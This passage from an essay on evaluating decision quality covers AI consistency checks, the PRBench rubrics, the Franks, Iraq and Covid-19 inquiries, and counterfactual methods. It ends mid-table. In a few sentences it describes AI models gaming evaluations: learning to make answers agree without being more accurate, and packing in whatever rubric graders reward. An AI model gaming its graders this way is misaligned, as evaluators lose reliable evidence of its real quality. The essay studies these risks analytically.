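- If they do, the chance of war is 50%.
- If they don't, the chance of war is 10%.
- The overall chance of war is 10%.

The first three estimates imply an overall chance of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22%, so at least one of the four must be wrong. The stated 10% would be right only if the hardliners had no chance of being in control, because the adviser puts the chance of war at 10% even without them. The evaluator can spot this inconsistency without waiting to see whether war breaks out, and can ask the adviser which figure to change.

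An adviser who reasons carefully from false beliefs can pass every consistency check and still be wrong. Suppose a second adviser puts the chance of hardliners at 30%, the chance of war at 5% with them and 1% without them, and the overall chance of war at 2.2%. These figures are perfectly consistent. But if the true chance of war is 22%, the second adviser's overall estimate is almost 20 points off, while the first adviser's is only 12 points off.

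Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr applied the idea to AI systems in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), because such checks work even when nobody knows the right answer. They found contradictions in all three areas they tested. A chess program gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4, a language model, predicted that sporting records would get better and then worse, which is impossible. An AI system acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a serious crime to the person's history. These checks take little effort, and a failed one is solid evidence of error. But a model trained to pass them may learn to make its answers agree without making them more accurate.

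### Expert rubrics for AI reasoning

Consistency checks apply only to answers that are logically related. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics, which are lists of things a good answer should or should not contain, to grade a whole piece of advice. For the study, 182 professionals in law and finance wrote 1,100 questions like those their clients ask. For each question, an expert wrote between 10 and 30 criteria, each a single point that a grader can mark as true or false, and gave each a weight from −10 to 10. On a question about how a bank should keep enough liquid assets in a crisis, for example, an answer earns 10 points if it gives at least three numerical warning signs.

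A language model then marks each criterion as met or not, and the score is

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights).

Suppose the positive criteria are worth 10, 10, 7 and 3 points, and a fifth deducts 5 for citing an irrelevant law. An answer that meets the first and third but cites the law scores (10 + 7 − 5) / 30 = 0.40.

Other experts checked the criteria and accepted 93.9% of them. Two experts grading the same answers agreed with a kappa of 0.59, and the grading model agreed with the experts about as well, at 0.60. The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for an expert grader, but the experts' own kappa shows that they often disagreed about criteria that were supposed to be objective. The best of the 20 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, scored about 0.5 overall and just under 0.4 on the hardest questions. Common failings included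 wrong judgments and correct conclusions supported by incomplete or opaque reasoning.

These experts had no outcome to look back on when they wrote their criteria, so they avoided the biases of reviewers who know how a decision turned out. But nobody has checked whether clients who follow high-scoring advice do better. The final recommendation may also have little effect on the score. If a typical question has 16 positive criteria worth an average of 7 points each, the total is 112 points, and a criterion for recommending the right option can be worth at most 10, or about 9%. Even if recommending the wrong option also carries a 10-point penalty, a model that gets the decision wrong could lose less than a fifth of the marks.

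The rubrics also grade the answer rather than the person who asked for it. A finance director might read an excellent answer and ignore it, or follow a poor one because it was confidently worded.

### When an AI system fills in the checklist

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony wrote a 12-question checklist for executives reviewing a team's recommendation. One question is whether the team explored alternatives. A leader who has already decided can now ask a language model for five alternatives, a balanced memo and a paragraph of caveats. The file will then look better on a checklist like this, although the thinking behind the choice hasn't changed.

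A complete decision file used to be better evidence of careful thought because it took effort to produce. Suppose that leaders think carefully about 40% of their decisions, and that 80% of the careful decisions and 20% of the careless ones leave a complete file. A decision with a complete file then has a 73% chance of having been careful. If AI help increases those shares to 95% and 90%, that chance falls to 41%, barely above the original 40%. The average process score would rise sharply even though leaders were thinking no more carefully.

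The problem may grow because AI developers have begun to use rubrics as rewards in training. Criteria that deduct points for irrelevant material provide some protection, and the models that wrote the longest answers in PRBench did not get the best scores. But a model that has learned what graders look for can include it all in a short answer.

AI help can improve the decision itself as well as the written record of it. If a model had suggested a private approach to Khrushchev and someone in the ExComm had then argued for it, the group would have avoided a real defect. An evaluator can check the dates on the documents to see whether the help came in time to affect the decision. Alternatives that first appear after the leader chose played no part in the choice. For earlier alternatives, the evaluator can ask the leader to explain, without consulting the memo, why they rejected the second-best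 option and what news would have led them to choose it. Someone who weighed the options can usually answer, and the answers are hard to prepare in advance if the evaluator picks the option to ask about.

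## Official inquiries and historians' second verdicts

The members of an official inquiry mostly check the dates on documents and question the people who wrote them. They see far more evidence than the researchers who scored historical crises, and they can spend years on one decision, but they know how it turned out. A second panel rarely judges the same decision independently, so nobody can calculate how far two inquiries would agree.

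### How an inquiry reaches a verdict

In Britain, the government normally decides whether to hold an inquiry and sets its terms of reference, which define the questions and period it covers. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, Boris Johnson set that inquiry's terms while he was prime minister, although his own decisions were among its main subjects. Margaret Thatcher announced a review of the events leading up to the Falklands War six days after the Argentine invasion. Hansard (1983), the record of debates in Parliament, shows that she consulted the opposition after Britain had retaken the islands.

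A statutory inquiry, such as the Covid-19 inquiry, can order people to hand over documents and give evidence under oath. In 2023 the Cabinet Office went to court to avoid giving that inquiry Boris Johnson's unredacted WhatsApp messages, and lost. The Falklands and Iraq inquiries were committees of privy counsellors, senior figures whom the government trusts with secret papers. They had no power to compel anyone, so they depended on the government's cooperation.

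Before publishing, an inquiry normally warns the people it intends to criticise and considers their replies. This catches factual errors, but it takes time and may soften the criticism, since people who would find the draft too lenient never see it.

The panel must also choose between asking whether leaders acted reasonably on the information they had and asking whether they should have obtained more. Under the first standard, a minister who never asked for an updated intelligence assessment can defend himself by truthfully saying that nothing in his papers pointed to an attack.

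### The Franks report on the Falklands

Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory that it also claimed, on 2 April 1982, and British forces retook them that June. *Falkland Islands Review* (Franks, Barber and colleagues, 1983) examined whether the government could have foreseen or prevented the invasion. The inquiry's six members, who included former ministers from both main parties, saw every intelligence report on the islands since the start of 1981. They heard oral evidence in 39 sessions and finished within six months. They undertook to judge, without hindsight, whether ministers and officials had acted reasonably on the information available at the time.

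The Franks Committee concluded that the British government could not have foreseen Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands. The ruling military junta probably gave the order no earlier than 31 March. Britain had no satellite pictures of Argentine forces and nobody tracking their movements inside Argentina. All of the committee's witnesses told it that they had not thought an invasion likely at the beginning of April. Ministers had an obvious reason to say this, but Falkland Islanders and outside specialists said the same.

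This is good evidence that nobody could have predicted the date. But the government needed only a rough idea of the risk to decide whether to protect the islands. In July 1981, British intelligence had warned of a high risk that Argentina would turn to more forcible measures, swiftly and without warning, if it became frustrated with negotiations. Suppose an invasion would cost 100 times as much as keeping a submarine nearby, and the submarine would have an even chance of deterring one. Sending it would then be worthwhile if the chance of an invasion was above 2%, even if nobody could say when it would come.

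The committee considered whether the government should have sent a small naval force earlier. It thought the situation before talks with Argentina in late February did not justify one. On 5 March, about the last day ships could have left and arrived in time, officials told the foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, that an earlier government had secretly sent two frigates and a nuclear-powered submarine in 1977. He asked whether Argentina had known about them. When the officials said no, he decided the precedent was less relevant. The committee found this reasonable, but thought the government should have considered deterrence more widely. The government sent a submarine on 29 March, and the committee also saw a case for sending one a few days earlier. But the journey took about two weeks, so a submarine sent a few days earlier would still have arrived after the invasion.

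Carrington's question was a good one because, if Argentina never learned of the ships in 1977, they could not have deterred it. In that case, the peace that year is no evidence that another secret force would have prevented the 1982 invasion. An announced force might have prevented it, but it might also have ended the negotiations or provoked an attack.

The committee found several faults in how the government reached its decisions. It concluded that the government should not have announced the withdrawal of HMS Endurance, the only regular naval ship in the area, because Argentina could take this as a sign that Britain was losing interest. After January 1981, ministers did not formally discuss Falklands policy outside the Foreign Office until the crisis had begun. Intelligence staff considered updating the July assessment at least four times but never completed a new one.

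Despite these faults, the committee did not criticize or blame the government for the junta's decision to invade. It said nobody could judge what would have happened if ministers had acted differently. This uncertainty is a reason not to hold the government responsible for the invasion, but it doesn't show that the government decided well. Going more than a year without a proper discussion was a defect in the process, even if a meeting would have changed nothing.

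James Callaghan, who had been prime minister in 1977, complained that Franks painted a splendid picture for 338 paragraphs and then "chucked a bucket of whitewash over it". According to MercoPress (2022), Franks thought that the government deserved some criticism but that there could be "no hanging conclusion", because no government is to blame for another's reckless aggression. Carrington had resigned three days after the invasion, long before anyone had reviewed his decisions.

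### The Iraq Inquiry

In March 2003, Britain joined the American invasion of Iraq on the grounds that Saddam Hussein had kept chemical and biological weapons and wanted nuclear ones. It later emerged that Iraq had dismantled its weapons programmes. *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* (2016) says that his inquiry asked whether it was right and necessary to invade when Britain did, and whether Britain should have prepared better for what followed. The inquiry took seven years and produced a 2.6-million-word report, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iraq war plan 'wholly inadequate,' UK report finds after 7-year inquiry*.

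The Iraq Inquiry (2016) concluded that war was not a last resort in March 2003, because diplomatic options remained. Two of its other findings are more relevant to decision quality, because they identify omissions that would have been faults even if soldiers had found weapons of mass destruction. Neither the Joint Intelligence Committee nor the officials working on policy ever identified and examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had such weapons. No minister or senior official commissioned a systematic comparison of the options, although the Inquiry named five occasions when somebody could have done so.

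One minister, Robin Cook, drew a different conclusion from the same information and resigned on 17 March. He said that Iraq probably had no weapons of mass destruction "in the commonly understood sense", meaning a device it could use against a city, though he thought it probably had battlefield chemical munitions. His dissent weakens the excuse that anyone who saw the intelligence would have supported the war. It doesn't show that his judgment was better in general, because after any failure someone can usually find a critic who was right.

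Tony Blair, the prime minister, told the Inquiry that only hindsight showed the aftermath would be harder than the military campaign. The Inquiry rejected this and listed the warnings he had received. In September 2002 his chief of staff wrote of the need to stop "a terrible bloodletting of revenge", and his ambassador in Washington predicted that Iraq would make pacifying Afghanistan look like child's play. In February 2003 the Washington embassy reported that American planning for the aftermath was very rudimentary.

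People who knew what happened picked these warnings out of a vast archive, so the list can't show how prominent they were at the time. Blair's own words are better evidence that the danger was clearly understood before the invasion. On 15 January 2003 he told the heads of the armed forces that the "issue" was the aftermath. Nine days later he told President George W. Bush that the biggest risk was fighting among Iraqis. But he never made a satisfactory plan for the aftermath a condition of British participation, and did not ask for advice on whether the lack of one should change the terms.

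The Inquiry found that peaceful options remained, but its own account suggests that the invasion would have gone ahead without Britain, because Bush was determined not to postpone it. On 11 March the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, told Blair that he needed a "Plan B" for staying out if he could not win the support of most Labour MPs. The realistic alternative for Britain was therefore probably an American war without British troops. Judging Blair's choice means comparing the actual invasion with that war as well as with continued inspections.

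### The Covid-19 Inquiry and the 23,000 deaths

The Covid-19 Inquiry quantified what a different decision would have achieved. Its second report, published in November 2025, covers the main political decisions of the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The Inquiry examined 2 million documents, judged 180,000 of them relevant and heard 166 witnesses, according to The Irish Times' *UK Covid inquiry* (2025). It summed up the governments' response as "too little, too late".

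The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that by 13 March 2020 it was clear that the country had several times more cases than the government had thought. On 16 March the government advised people to isolate and keep their distance, and on 23 March it imposed a mandatory lockdown. The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. It said this would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000.

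*Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, a 2026 letter from the Inquiry's secretary to the statistics regulator, attributes the figure to a paper by Knock and colleagues. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, had based his evidence on that paper. Researchers produce estimates of this kind by fitting a model of the epidemic to records such as hospital admissions and deaths, then running it again with an earlier lockdown. *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) devotes a section to the uncertainty and validation of models, so the Inquiry had access to the caveats.

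If 23,000 deaths are 48% of the total, the total was about 48,000. As a rough approximation, if deaths over the whole wave are proportional to the number of people infected when the lockdown begins, the lives saved by acting a week earlier depend on how fast infections grew during that week.

| Growth in infections, 16 to 23 March | Deaths avoided by locking down a week earlier |
|---|---|
| Up 20% | 8,000 |
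| Doubled | 24,000 |
| Quadrupled | 36,000 |

If people were already staying at home after the advice of 16 March, infections were growing more slowly and an earlier lockdown would have achieved less. A model that left out the voluntary measures would overstate the benefit. Connah writes that the paper did not make clear that it accounted for them, a point the regulator had confirmed with Ferguson.

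In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19*, a letter of 19 February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation objected to how the Inquiry's executive summary worded the estimate. The claim was stated with more certainty as it moved from the full report to the public.

| Where the figure appears | How certain it sounds |
|---|---|
| Full report | It is "estimated" that an earlier lockdown "could have" reduced deaths |
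| Executive summary | Modelling "has established" that it "would have" |
| "In Brief" summary | "Modelling shows" that there "would have been" fewer deaths |
| BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* | The delay "led to 23,000 more deaths", according to the report |

Hill described caveats disappearing in the same way when analysis moves up an organisation. Connah conceded that "established" was too definitive, but said the finding on timing rested on all the evidence, not just one model. The regulator had not questioned that finding. But the Inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, relied on a consensus of evidence that came mostly from witnesses who knew how the first wave had gone. They may have found it easier to agree on the right date than advisers did at the time.

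Other critics go further. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled historical fact. Signatories of an open letter in Collateral Global's *Analysis of UK Covid Inquiry* allege a more basic bias. They argue that the Inquiry grew out of petitions by bereaved families, and that people who had suffered in other ways had little opportunity to bring their own. Rewording the estimate would not address this complaint about who gets heard.

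The figure of 23,000 also covers only one alternative. The Inquiry thought voluntary measures before 16 March might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary, but its summary does not quantify this. The figure excludes deaths in later waves and the harm that restrictions did to education and work.

For the autumn of 2020, the Inquiry could compare governments that had acted differently. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown, while England tried weaker restrictions before locking down on 5 November. This comparison is more informative than studying one country, although four nations are too few to separate the effect of policy from their other differences. No such comparison is possible for the first lockdown, because all four imposed it on the same day.

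### What inquiries miss

Inquiries mostly follow failures, and their terms of reference can leave out a gamble that succeeded. The Franks inquiry covered only the period up to the invasion of the Falklands, so it did not assess the decision to send a task force 8,000 miles to retake the islands, which was probably the riskiest choice and worked. The Covid-19 Inquiry did examine a lucky escape. It said that the four governments took a risk in the second half of 2021, and that the consequences would have been disastrous if the vaccines had been less effective or the Omicron variant as severe as earlier ones. But the inquiry was already examining the pandemic because of the earlier deaths.

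Knowing the outcome may also affect how harshly a panel judges, even if it has promised to avoid hindsight. Franks's committee knew that Britain had won, and was lenient about missed meetings and an outdated assessment. The Iraq Inquiry found comparable gaps before a war that went badly, and was much more severe. Blair chose to go to war, while Thatcher's government was attacked, which is a good reason to treat the cases differently. But outcome bias would produce the same pattern, and two cases aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

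Long inquiries also report too late to help the people they examine. The Iraq Inquiry published its findings 13 years after the invasion, when Blair had been out of office for nine. NEN's *COVID verdict* reported in November 2025 that the Covid-19 Inquiry planned to publish its final report by summer 2027, more than seven years after the first lockdown. The Franks committee finished much faster, partly because it took evidence in private and dealt with a narrower question.

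### The missile crisis reconsidered

Historians can reopen a verdict when new evidence appears, as they have repeatedly done with the Cuban missile crisis. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, admitted that he had edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis to hide the bargain over the missiles in Turkey. News of the short-range warheads followed in 1992, and the story of the submarine B-59 became widely known only at the Havana conference of October 2002.

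The warheads make an invasion look even more dangerous than Kennedy knew, so his refusal to invade looks better. His blockade looks worse, though, because the American ships that frightened the captain of the submarine B-59 were there to enforce it. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, on his own and with Richard Ned Lebow, has argued that luck played a large part in the peaceful ending, and that people who credit it to good management overestimate how far leaders can control a nuclear crisis.

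Defenders of Kennedy reply that he reduced how much he relied on luck. The blockade gave Khrushchev time to back down. After the American pilot's death on 27 October, Kennedy held off the retaliation his advisers had planned for such a case. If the blockade carried a 10% risk of nuclear war and an air strike 40%, for example, the blockade would have been the better choice even though Kennedy still needed luck.

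Kennedy's critics have a stronger case when they point to risks he could have avoided during the Cuban missile crisis. The American navy dropped small practice charges to signal Soviet submarines to surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of the signal, but the crew of the submarine B-59 apparently never received it. If a different signal, or a private approach to Khrushchev, would have cut the risk of war from, say, 10% to 5% without giving up much else, Kennedy's process was worse than his defenders claim. Nobody knows the actual percentages. Sorensen recalled that Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later thought the risk had been small.

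### Historians' rankings of presidents

Rankings measure changes in reputation. The American broadcaster C-SPAN has repeatedly asked historians to score presidents on ten qualities, including crisis leadership, and ranked the presidents by total score.

| President | 2000 | 2009 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwight Eisenhower | 9th | 8th | 5th | 5th |
| John F. Kennedy | 8th | 6th | 8th | 8th |
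| Ulysses Grant | 33rd | 23rd | 22nd | 20th |

Eisenhower's rise began much earlier. A poll of historians in 1962, a year after he left office, placed him 22nd out of 31. Many of them thought he had left the work of government to others. His private papers, once available, gave historians better evidence of how he made decisions and showed that he had closely directed policy behind the scenes. Grant's rise owes more to a change in what historians value, especially the greater weight they now give to his efforts to protect the rights of former slaves after the Civil War. That is a good reason to change a ranking, but it adds no evidence about what Grant knew or how he reasoned.

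Kennedy had the same rank in the last survey as in the first, although the story of B-59 became widely known between the first and second. An overall ranking is too coarse to show a changed view of one decision, even one that important. The panels also grew from 58 historians in 2000 to 142 in 2021, so some changes in rank may be due to who was asked.

### What an inquiry would need from an AI adviser

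Franks's committee received folders of the relevant papers that Thatcher had personally seen. An inquiry into a decision made with AI advice would need an equivalent for the leader's exchanges with the system, or with staff who used it on the leader's behalf:

- every prompt, with any standing instructions and the documents that the system could consult;
- the exact version of the model, with its settings, because developers update and withdraw models;
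- every answer, including those that staff discarded;
- the text that the leader read, with the time, and any summary or edits made along the way;
- the leader's own preference before seeing the advice.

An inquiry needs to see the discarded answers because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model recommends a blockade in 70% of runs and an air strike in 30%. An aide who wants an air strike and asks five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one answer that recommends it (1 − 0.7⁵). If the file contains only that answer, the inquiry will think the model favoured an air strike, when it usually recommended a blockade. The inquiry may not be able to check this by asking the question again years later, because the model may no longer be available.

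General records law already covers some exchanges between officials and AI systems. Under American law, a federal record can take any form, so these exchanges can qualify, but an official still has to save them. In 2025 the British government released the ChatGPT exchanges of its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, after the magazine New Scientist requested them under freedom of information law. Under British guidance from 2023 on WhatsApp and other private channels, ministers and officials should transfer significant government information to official systems. If a similar rule applied to AI advice, they would still have to decide what was significant before anyone knew whether the decision it informed would need an inquiry.

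The European Union's AI Act has a more specific rule, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Even where the rule applies, six months is too short for official inquiries. Franks's committee, the fastest of the three, first met almost four months after the invasion and wanted papers going back to 1965.

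## Reasoning about what would have happened otherwise

Franks's committee said nobody could judge what would have happened had British ministers acted differently, while the Covid-19 Inquiry used a model to estimate in numbers what a different decision would have led to. Anyone who says a decision helped or did harm is making a judgment about what would have happened otherwise. In *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, Fearon (1991) argues that without an experiment there are only two ways to support the claim that one event caused another. An analyst can imagine the same case without the supposed cause and argue about what would have followed, or can look for similar real cases that lack the cause.

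Many European leaders in 1914 believed that whoever attacked first would have an enormous advantage. To find out whether this belief helped cause the First World War, Stephen Van Evera asked how leaders would have behaved in July 1914 had they known that defenders had the advantage. He concluded that the quarrel between Austria and Serbia would probably have stayed small. His argument relies on facts about 1914 and on the general principle that leaders act sensibly given their beliefs. A researcher could instead study many disputes and check whether they escalated more often where the belief was strong.

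Comparing real cases still depends on imagined ones. If countries that adopted a policy grew faster than countries that didn't, we can credit the policy with the difference only if the two groups would have grown equally fast without it. Fearon shows that this assumption is itself a counterfactual. Random assignment makes it true, apart from chance, but strategic decisions such as blockades aren't randomly assigned.

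### Testing an imagined air strike

Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for a sound counterfactual in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, credits them with the first systematic set of rules and adds some of his own. Morgan claims that if Kennedy had attacked Cuba instead of announcing a blockade on 22 October 1962, somebody would probably have used nuclear weapons. This claim is a good one to test because much of the praise for Kennedy depends on it.

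Spelling out the steps between an attack and its result makes the claim clearer, because the attack could be an air strike on the missile sites or a strike followed by an invasion, and the result could be one warhead fired at Guantánamo or the destruction of whole cities. It also shows how unlikely a long chain can be, since its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Suppose there was a 60% chance that a strike would lead to an invasion, a 60% chance that Soviet troops would then fire a nuclear weapon, and a 60% chance that this would end in attacks on cities. The chance of the whole sequence is only 22%, even though each step is more likely than not.

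The imagined change must also be compatible with the real history that the argument keeps, a requirement that the philosopher Nelson Goodman called cotenability. Soviet troops in Cuba fired no nuclear weapons in October 1962, but someone who thinks an air strike would have been safe cannot simply assume the same restraint, because those troops were facing a blockade rather than bombing. Scott Sagan raised a similar objection to Van Evera's argument about 1914, replying that purely defensive armies could not have protected their allies, which might have caused wars of a different kind.

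Historical consistency means changing as little of the past as possible. The air strike meets this requirement well, because Kennedy's advisers debated it for days and he returned to it himself. Fearon expects specific policy decisions to meet this sort of requirement more easily than large causes such as nationalism. A private approach to Khrushchev meets it less well. Levy would count a neglected option as a small change if leaders overlooked it, but not if they avoided it because they feared the reaction at home. Kennedy may have had that fear, since he faced elections in November.

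This criterion suits historians who want to know what caused an event, but it can mislead someone who is judging a decision. A leader who never considered the best option has made a worse decision than one who narrowly rejected it, yet the criterion makes that omission harder to examine. The historian Paul Schroeder's approach is better for judging decisions because he wants historians to study the options that leaders failed to see as well as those they discussed.

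Established theory needs to support the steps from the air strike to nuclear war, and the claim is weaker here. Governments retaliate when an enemy kills their soldiers, according to one theory, but back away from a war that would destroy them, according to another. Levy concedes that international relations has few well-established laws, so a writer can usually find a respectable theory for either outcome.

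Tetlock and Belkin also ask that a counterfactual be consistent with known statistical patterns. By 1962 no nuclear power had bombed another's nuclear missiles, so there was no such pattern to check against. Levy thinks rejecting a counterfactual for that reason goes too far, and would accept other evidence, including documents that record what leaders meant to do in various circumstances. The Soviet missiles near Guantánamo are also non-statistical evidence, although they show what the troops could have done, but not whether they would have done it.

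The last criterion, projectability, requires that the principle behind the argument also make predictions about other real cases. Suppose Morgan's defenders say that local commanders under pressure exceed their orders. The Soviet deputy commander who had the American spy plane shot down did that, but his case is part of the crisis they are trying to explain. They would need to show that commanders did the same in other crises, including some commanders who controlled nuclear weapons.

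The claim is clear enough once specified and needs only a small change to history, but the evidence for its later steps is thin. The criteria help find the weak step in an argument, but they don't provide a probability of war, which an evaluator would need to compare the air strike with the blockade.

### When history returns to its old course

Even if a different decision would have changed the next week, later events might have restored the original course. In February 1965 the Vietcong attacked an American base at Pleiku, and many accounts treat the attack as an important cause of American escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, disagreed: "Pleikus are like streetcars; if you miss one, another will come along shortly."

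The same objection applies to Richard Ned Lebow's argument that the First World War would almost certainly not have happened without the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. Lebow thinks that by 1917 Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany to adopt a more defensive plan, which would have made war less likely. Levy replies that German leaders could foresee this and would have had a strong motive to start the war before then.

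How much the murder mattered therefore depends on how far ahead we look. Suppose that without it there was a 20% chance each year of some other crisis that started the same war. The murder then raised the probability of war in the first year from 20% to 100%. Over five years, the probability without it would have been 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%, so the murder added only 33 percentage points. A longer period gives other events more chances to bring about the same outcome, and unforeseen events more chances to bring about a different one. Levy therefore has more confidence in short-range counterfactuals.

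Harvey's *President Al Gore and the 2003 Iraq War* (2012) argues that Gore would also have invaded Iraq had he won the 2000 election, which would have taken only a few different ballots in Florida. This challenges the usual explanation, which attributes the war to George W. Bush and his advisers and so suggests that Gore would have kept the peace. Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion, the failures of American intelligence and how Saddam Hussein would probably have behaved. As Saunders points out, the argument relies on structural factors that would have been the same under either president.

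Levy calls Harvey's analysis widely praised but contested. Even if it is right, it is little help in judging whether invading was a good decision. It would mean that Bush had less personal influence on events, but invading could still have been a mistake even if the other candidate would have done it too.

### Experts and their politics

The criteria leave much to judgment, and Tetlock later found that experts' political outlook predicted which counterfactuals they found plausible. In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999), he asked specialists about alternative histories of the Soviet Union. Conservatives, for example, were more inclined than liberals to believe that the Cold War would have lasted longer without Ronald Reagan's hard line.

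Tetlock then asked specialists to imagine that researchers had discovered documents in the Kremlin's archives. He varied whether the documents supported or contradicted a particular counterfactual. The specialists were more critical of the research when they disliked its conclusion.

Some of this may be reasonable, since a historian with good grounds for a belief should suspect a document that contradicts it, just as a doctor repeats a test that gives an astonishing result. But applied consistently, the habit can move experts' views further apart even when they read the same balanced evidence. Suppose one expert gives an 80% probability to the claim that Reagan hastened the end of the Cold War, and another gives it 20%. They read two documents, one twice as likely to exist if the claim is true and the other twice as likely to exist if it is false. If they weighed both documents fairly, their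 probabilities would not change, because the documents cancel out. If each expert instead dismisses the document that contradicts their view and accepts the other, they move to 89% and 11%.

Levy reports that working through alternative histories can partly correct hindsight bias by reminding people that events might have gone differently. But it can also lead them to overestimate how likely the alternatives were. Tetlock and Lebow, in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), asked specialists about other ways the Cuban missile crisis might have ended. Those who considered a more violent ending in many separate versions gave it a higher total probability than those who considered it as a single possibility. Nobody knows the right probability, so it is hard to tell whether the exercise has reduced hindsight bias or introduced a new bias.

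In 1996 Tetlock had hoped that better rules would make counterfactual arguments more rigorous, but these findings made him doubt that experts would apply the rules against their own theories. He thought that simulating many alternative histories by computer was promising in theory but impractical. A government that wants an honest counterfactual could still borrow from his experiment by choosing reviewers who disagree about politics and asking them, before showing them any evidence, what evidence would change their minds.

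### Building a missing country from others

Synthetic control is a way to estimate a counterfactual from data. No single country may resemble the one under study, but a weighted mix of several may have followed nearly the same path until the decision. Researchers treat what happened to that mix afterwards as an estimate of what would have happened without the decision:

effect in year t = Yₜ − (w₁Y₁ₜ + w₂Y₂ₜ + … + wₙYₙₜ).

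Here Yₜ is the actual result for the country that made the decision, Y₁ₜ to Yₙₜ are the results for the comparison countries, and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. Researchers choose the weights that make the mix match the country as closely as possible before the decision, without using later results.

Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller used the method in *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method* (2015) to estimate what reunification in 1990 cost West Germany. The best match they could build from 16 other rich countries was 42% Austria, 22% the United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% the Netherlands. Income per person in this synthetic West Germany followed the real figure closely until 1990 and then rose above it. On average, reunification reduced West German income by about $1,600 per person a year between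 1990 and 2003, or 8% of its 1990 level.

To see whether chance could produce such a gap, they ran placebo tests, repeating the analysis for each of the other 16 countries as if it had reunified in 1990. For each country, they divided the typical gap after 1990 by the typical gap before it. West Germany had the largest ratio of the 17. If reunification had no effect and every country were equally likely to rank first, the chance of West Germany doing so would be 1 in 17, or 5.9%. With so few comparison countries, no effect, however large, could have met the customary 5% limit. They also repeated the West German analysis as if reunification had happened in 1975, and no comparable gap appeared.

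The method assumes the decision did not affect the comparison countries. Austria trades heavily with Germany, so this is doubtful. If reunification had raised Austrian income by 2%, the synthetic figure would be about 0.8% too high (0.42 × 2%), which is small next to the estimated loss. A larger problem is that the estimate covers only West German income. It leaves out what East Germans gained and the value Germans placed on unity, so we can't judge from it whether Chancellor Helmut Kohl decided well.

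The method fails completely for the missile crisis. A nuclear war would have affected every country that might serve as a comparison, and none of them had just found a rival's missiles on a nearby island. The years before the crisis also give no way to choose among mixes of countries. Income varies from year to year, so a mix that has tracked it for 30 years has passed a demanding test. But no country had been in a war between nuclear powers before October 1962, so every mix would match the American record perfectly and be equally believable.

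### Leaders who died in office

Another approach uses events that change a country's leader more or less at random. Voters and plotters often remove leaders because the economy is doing badly, so comparing growth before and after an election or a coup is a poor way to measure a leader's effect. A leader's fatal heart attack provides a better test because its timing usually has little to do with the economy.

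In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents after the Second World War, and compared their countries' economic growth in the years before and after each death. Growth changed more than it normally does from one period to the next, mainly in autocracies. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

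Easterly and Pennings found that economic growth is usually too noisy to reveal a single leader's effect. But data from the deaths of many leaders can show that leaders differ. Suppose yearly noise in growth has a standard deviation of 5 points, and we compare average growth in the five years before and after each death. The change in average growth would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points if all leaders were equally good, and about 3.8 if they differed by 1.5 points. With 57 deaths, a researcher has a good chance of detecting the wider spread.

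*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compares successful and failed assassination attempts on national leaders. Comparing countries with and without attempts would be misleading, because attempts are more common in troubled countries. But once someone has fired a gun or thrown a bomb, whether the leader dies is largely a matter of chance. Of the 298 attempts in the study, which covers 1875 to 2004, 59 succeeded. A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was killed than after one survived an attempt. The deaths also affected the intensity of conflicts, though less clearly. Levy regards the study as strong evidence that individual leaders matter.

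John F. Kennedy's death was one of the 59, but the study can't show what he would have done in Vietnam, because it estimates an average over many leaders and successors. Each death also replaced the whole leader, with all his beliefs, advisers and habits, so the study cannot isolate the effect of a single decision. An evaluator could use the result to argue that the choice of leader is important, but not to judge whether the blockade was wise.

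### What a perfect trial leaves unknown

Suppose researchers could run a perfect trial of AI advice, with thousands of comparable decisions, random assignment and an agreed measure of success. Leaders succeed in 60% of decisions made with the advice and 50% of those made without it, so the average benefit is 10 percentage points. A leader who has just succeeded with the advice may instead want to know whether that particular decision would have failed without it.

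The probability of necessity is the probability that a decision that succeeded with help would have failed without it. To work it out, we can sort decisions into four types by whether they would succeed with help and whether they would succeed without it. The trial gives us only two totals. Decisions that succeed either way and those that succeed only with help add up to 60%, while decisions that succeed either way and those that succeed only without help add up to 50%. Many combinations fit these totals, and the table gives the two extremes.

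| Type of decision | Help needed least often | Help needed most often |
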